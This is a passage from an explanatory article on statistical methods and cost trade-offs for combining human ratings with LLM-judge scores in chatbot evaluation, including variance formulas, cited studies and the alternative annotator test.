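Let σ be the standard deviation of the human ratings, v that of the automatic scores, and ρ the Pearson correlation between them on single replies. Then

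Variance = σ²/n + λ²v²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λρσv/n

The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ / (v(1 + n/N)), which gives

Variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

The mean of n human ratings has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single rating. If the number of automatic scores, N, is very large, adding them multiplies this variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the automatic scores and the human ratings. This reduces the number of human ratings needed for the same precision by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves at most 25% of the ratings, and saving half of them requires a correlation of about 0.71.

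Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the team wants a standard error of 0.1. It pays $9.17 for each human rating and $0.12 for each automatic score, the prices given in the Rwandan study. The table assumes that the judge scores 1,000 replies in addition to those rated by humans. The total cost includes the automatic scores for both groups.

| | Human ratings needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
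| Humans alone | 100 | $917 |
| With a judge, correlation 0.3 | 92 | $975 |
| With a judge, correlation 0.5 | 77 | $835 |
| With a judge, correlation 0.8 | 39 | $482 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the automatic scores cost more than they save. Scoring fewer replies would be cheaper in all three cases. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, scoring only 500 further replies brings the total down to $441, although the team then needs 41 human ratings. The savings also depend on the price of a human rating. If a rating cost $1.53, as it would if the Rwandan fee covered six answers, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would save nothing.

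### Weak metrics and noisy raters

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang tried this approach in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), using BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and a metric based on sentence embeddings. They collected about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and of answers to search questions. The automatic metrics reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%, even though the researchers treated the metrics as free.

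One reason was that the metrics were poor at scoring single answers. For one question-answering system, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.31 with human judgement. Of 1,455 different answers, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5.

The other reason was disagreement among raters. An automatic score can help to predict what people would say on average about a reply, but it can't predict which of them will be in a harsh mood. If γ is the variance due to raters divided by the variance in the replies' true average ratings, the number of ratings falls by a factor of

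(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many people. For overall summary quality, γ was 1.00, so rater noise was as large as the real differences between summaries. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would then save 12.5% of the ratings, compared with 25% if there were no rater noise. Researchers using the simpler formula should therefore calculate the correlation from single ratings, which include that noise.

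Chaganty and colleagues estimated that a perfect metric would have cut the number of ratings by a factor of 2.38 to 7.25. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since their "perfect" metric was the average of the same two or three ratings it had to predict. With noiseless raters and the existing metrics, the factor would have been 1.42 to 1.69.

They also found a less noisy way to collect human judgements. Workers edited each summary until it read well, and the amount of editing became its score. This cut γ from 1.00 to 0.36. But an edited summary cost about $0.40 and a rated one about $0.15, so the higher price would cancel nearly all of the gain even with a perfect metric. Editing also measures something slightly different from rating, because a dull summary may need no corrections.

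### When the judge is no better than the chatbot

Model judges usually correlate with people better than BLEU does, so they should save more human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings when scores are 0 or 1, such as for incorrect or correct answers. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the tested system succeeds, no unbiased method that relies on a random sample can save more than half of the human labels.

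Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an automatic judge marks 900 of the 1,000 answers as an expert would. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as the chatbot. The judge's usefulness depends on which answers it marks wrongly.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 correct answers, catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 44% |
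| Rejects 50 correct answers, accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 20% |
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0 | none |

Even in the best case, the judge rejects 200 answers and only half of them are wrong. A rejection is still useful evidence, since only a tenth of all the answers are wrong, but the expert is as likely to accept a rejected answer as to reject it. If the chatbot and the judge improve at the same rate, the best case gets closer to 50% but never exceeds it. The result is worse if the judge makes more mistakes than the chatbot. The judge in the last row agrees with the expert 90% of the time and is useless, like the support assistant that never handed a customer over.

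In practice the savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and had GPT-4 judge the six models in the MT-Bench data. The largest possible saving was close to half for some models on MT-Bench but often much less on MMLU. The saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little, but the saving stayed below half whenever the judge was the weaker model.

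When the researchers used Llama-3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU without any correction, the ranking of the top ten models changed a great deal, although 79% of those answers were right. The ranking stayed almost intact with a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but whose errors were random.

The limit matters most to companies testing their newest model, because they may have no better model to judge it. It doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than writing one. The Mayo Clinic's judge, which checked answers about surgery against the clinic's guidance, was right more often than the assistant it graded. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.84 between the judge's verdicts and the physicians', which could reduce the number of physicians' ratings needed in a later evaluation of the same assistant by up to 70%.

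### Planning the number of reviews

Clinical researchers decide how many patients they need before a trial starts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, applies the same idea to evaluations with a model judge. The team first works out how many ratings it would need with humans alone, n*. It then estimates ρ² from a pilot study. If the judge scores M replies in total, including the rated ones, the number of human ratings needed is

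n = M(1 − ρ²) / (M/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's example, n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.70. By the variance formula above, the team needs 65 human reviews if it has 2,000 automatic scores. More automatic scores can reduce that number, but not below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

More automatic scores help much only if the judge's scores correlate strongly with human ratings. With n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.1, doubling the automatic scores from 200 to 400 reduces the number of human reviews needed from 95 to 92. With ρ² = 0.8, it reduces the number from 33 to 25.

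A team can also send more human reviews to the kinds of reply that the judge scores less accurately. One of Kim's examples has 500 replies of each of two kinds, with ρ² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other, and n* is 200. Under the best plan, people rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in all. By the formula, an equal split would need about 101 ratings, so the reduction is modest. The largest reduction Kim found from dividing reviews unequally was 12.9%. The team also needs to know each reply's chance of selection, so that it can weight the ratings to correct for the unequal chances.

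The main risk is that a pilot overestimates the correlation. If the team in the earlier example expected a correlation of 0.8 and collected 39 ratings, but the true correlation was 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.14 instead of the planned 0.1. The estimate would still be unbiased.

Very small samples also make the best weight hard to estimate. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared several corrections of this kind and used at least 200 expert labels, because the methods became unstable with fewer. That benchmark fitted statistical models, so a simple average may need fewer labels. Still, 39 ratings leave little room for error, and a cautious team would collect more.

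The pilot itself requires human ratings, but the method in *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used 32.5% fewer of them to measure a judge's correlation with people. It draws 20 random sets of replies and calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with those of other language models on each set. People then rate the set where that correlation is closest to its value across all the replies. This saved $1,041.67 in one medical case. The method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, but its error is smaller on average. The chosen set also isn't a simple random sample, so the team shouldn't reuse its ratings to correct the judge's average.

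### What 32 judges add

Since automatic scores are cheap, a team might try to replace human ratings with a large panel of LLM judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, using three sets of short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Many people had answered each question, often differently. The researchers compared the share of the 32 models that chose each answer with the share of people who did. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have matched the human shares as closely as the models did.

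The 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three sets. The researchers extrapolated that an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. When they counted only whether each answer was right or wrong, the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

The judges added so little because they tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, averaging 32 judges would have left about 3% of the error variance, but between 34% and 44% remained. In panels of five or seven judges, replacing one or two of the strongest with weaker models that made different mistakes could improve accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

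These were labels for short texts, and judges scoring conversations with a detailed rubric might duplicate each other more or less. But in the clinicians' study in Rwanda, models also agreed more with each other than with people. At $0.12 per score, 32 judges would cost $3.84 per reply, over 40% of the price of a clinician's rating. Two or three judges that make different mistakes would be better value.

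### The alternative annotator test

The combined estimate still needs human ratings for every new system, and it can't label single replies. A team that wants a model to take over a rater's job needs evidence that the model is good enough to do so. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a rule for this decision. It compares the model with each rater in turn:

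1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The evaluator sets one rater aside. For each item, the evaluator measures how closely the model agrees with the remaining raters and how closely the absent rater does.
3. The evaluator counts the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the absent rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
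4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every rater and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

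Suppose that on 100 replies the model agrees more closely with the other raters 20 times, the absent rater does so 25 times, and they tie 55 times. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.75 and the rater's is 0.80. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, the t-statistic is −2.2 and the model wins, at least before the correction for multiple tests. With an allowance of 0.1, the t-statistic is −0.7 and the model doesn't win. A model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the result may depend on ε.

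The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The table shows GPT-4o's results with a simple prompt on five of the datasets.

| Task | Raters | Did at least as well as the rater | Raters beaten | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 93% | 90% | Yes |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 76% | 69% | Yes |
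| Chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 77% | 75% | Yes |
| Comparing chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 77% | 0% | No |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 48% | 0% | No |

None of the six models beat any MT-Bench expert in this test, even though an earlier GPT-4 was well known for agreeing with such experts as often as they agreed with each other. The small amount of data may be part of the reason. Each MT-Bench expert had labelled about 82 items, compared with about 640 per expert in the emotional-support data, and most MT-Bench items had only two raters, so setting one aside left only one to compare with. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model is worse than the raters.

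An overall pass can also hide failures on particular qualities. In the emotional-support data, all the models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten qualities, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

Three raters and 100 items make 300 ratings, three times as many as the team in the earlier example needed to evaluate its chatbot without a judge. The test is worth the expense if the model will then label thousands of replies of the same kind. For a single evaluation, using the human ratings directly would be cheaper.

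### A version for scattered raters

The original test requires annotators to label the same items, which crowdworkers seldom all do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version without this requirement. Its team includes all three researchers behind the original. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each and replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if this doesn't increase disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by more than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed alpha must stay above 0.56, with enough data to rule out chance.

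The researchers tested 18 models, some of them released in 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. The higher figure somewhat overstates performance, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass. Results depended mostly on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but no model passed on judging persuasion. About 100 items were often enough.

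One image dataset had correct labels to check against. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on these images, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they were here, on 94% of the images.

The test is less informative when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only for an alpha of at least 0.2. Because the test pools everyone's labels, a model can also pass despite failing among a minority of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When a model had to pass separately in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma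 3 12B did. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Neither version can detect mistakes that the model and the raters both make, such as crediting a support agent for a refund that it promised but never issued.
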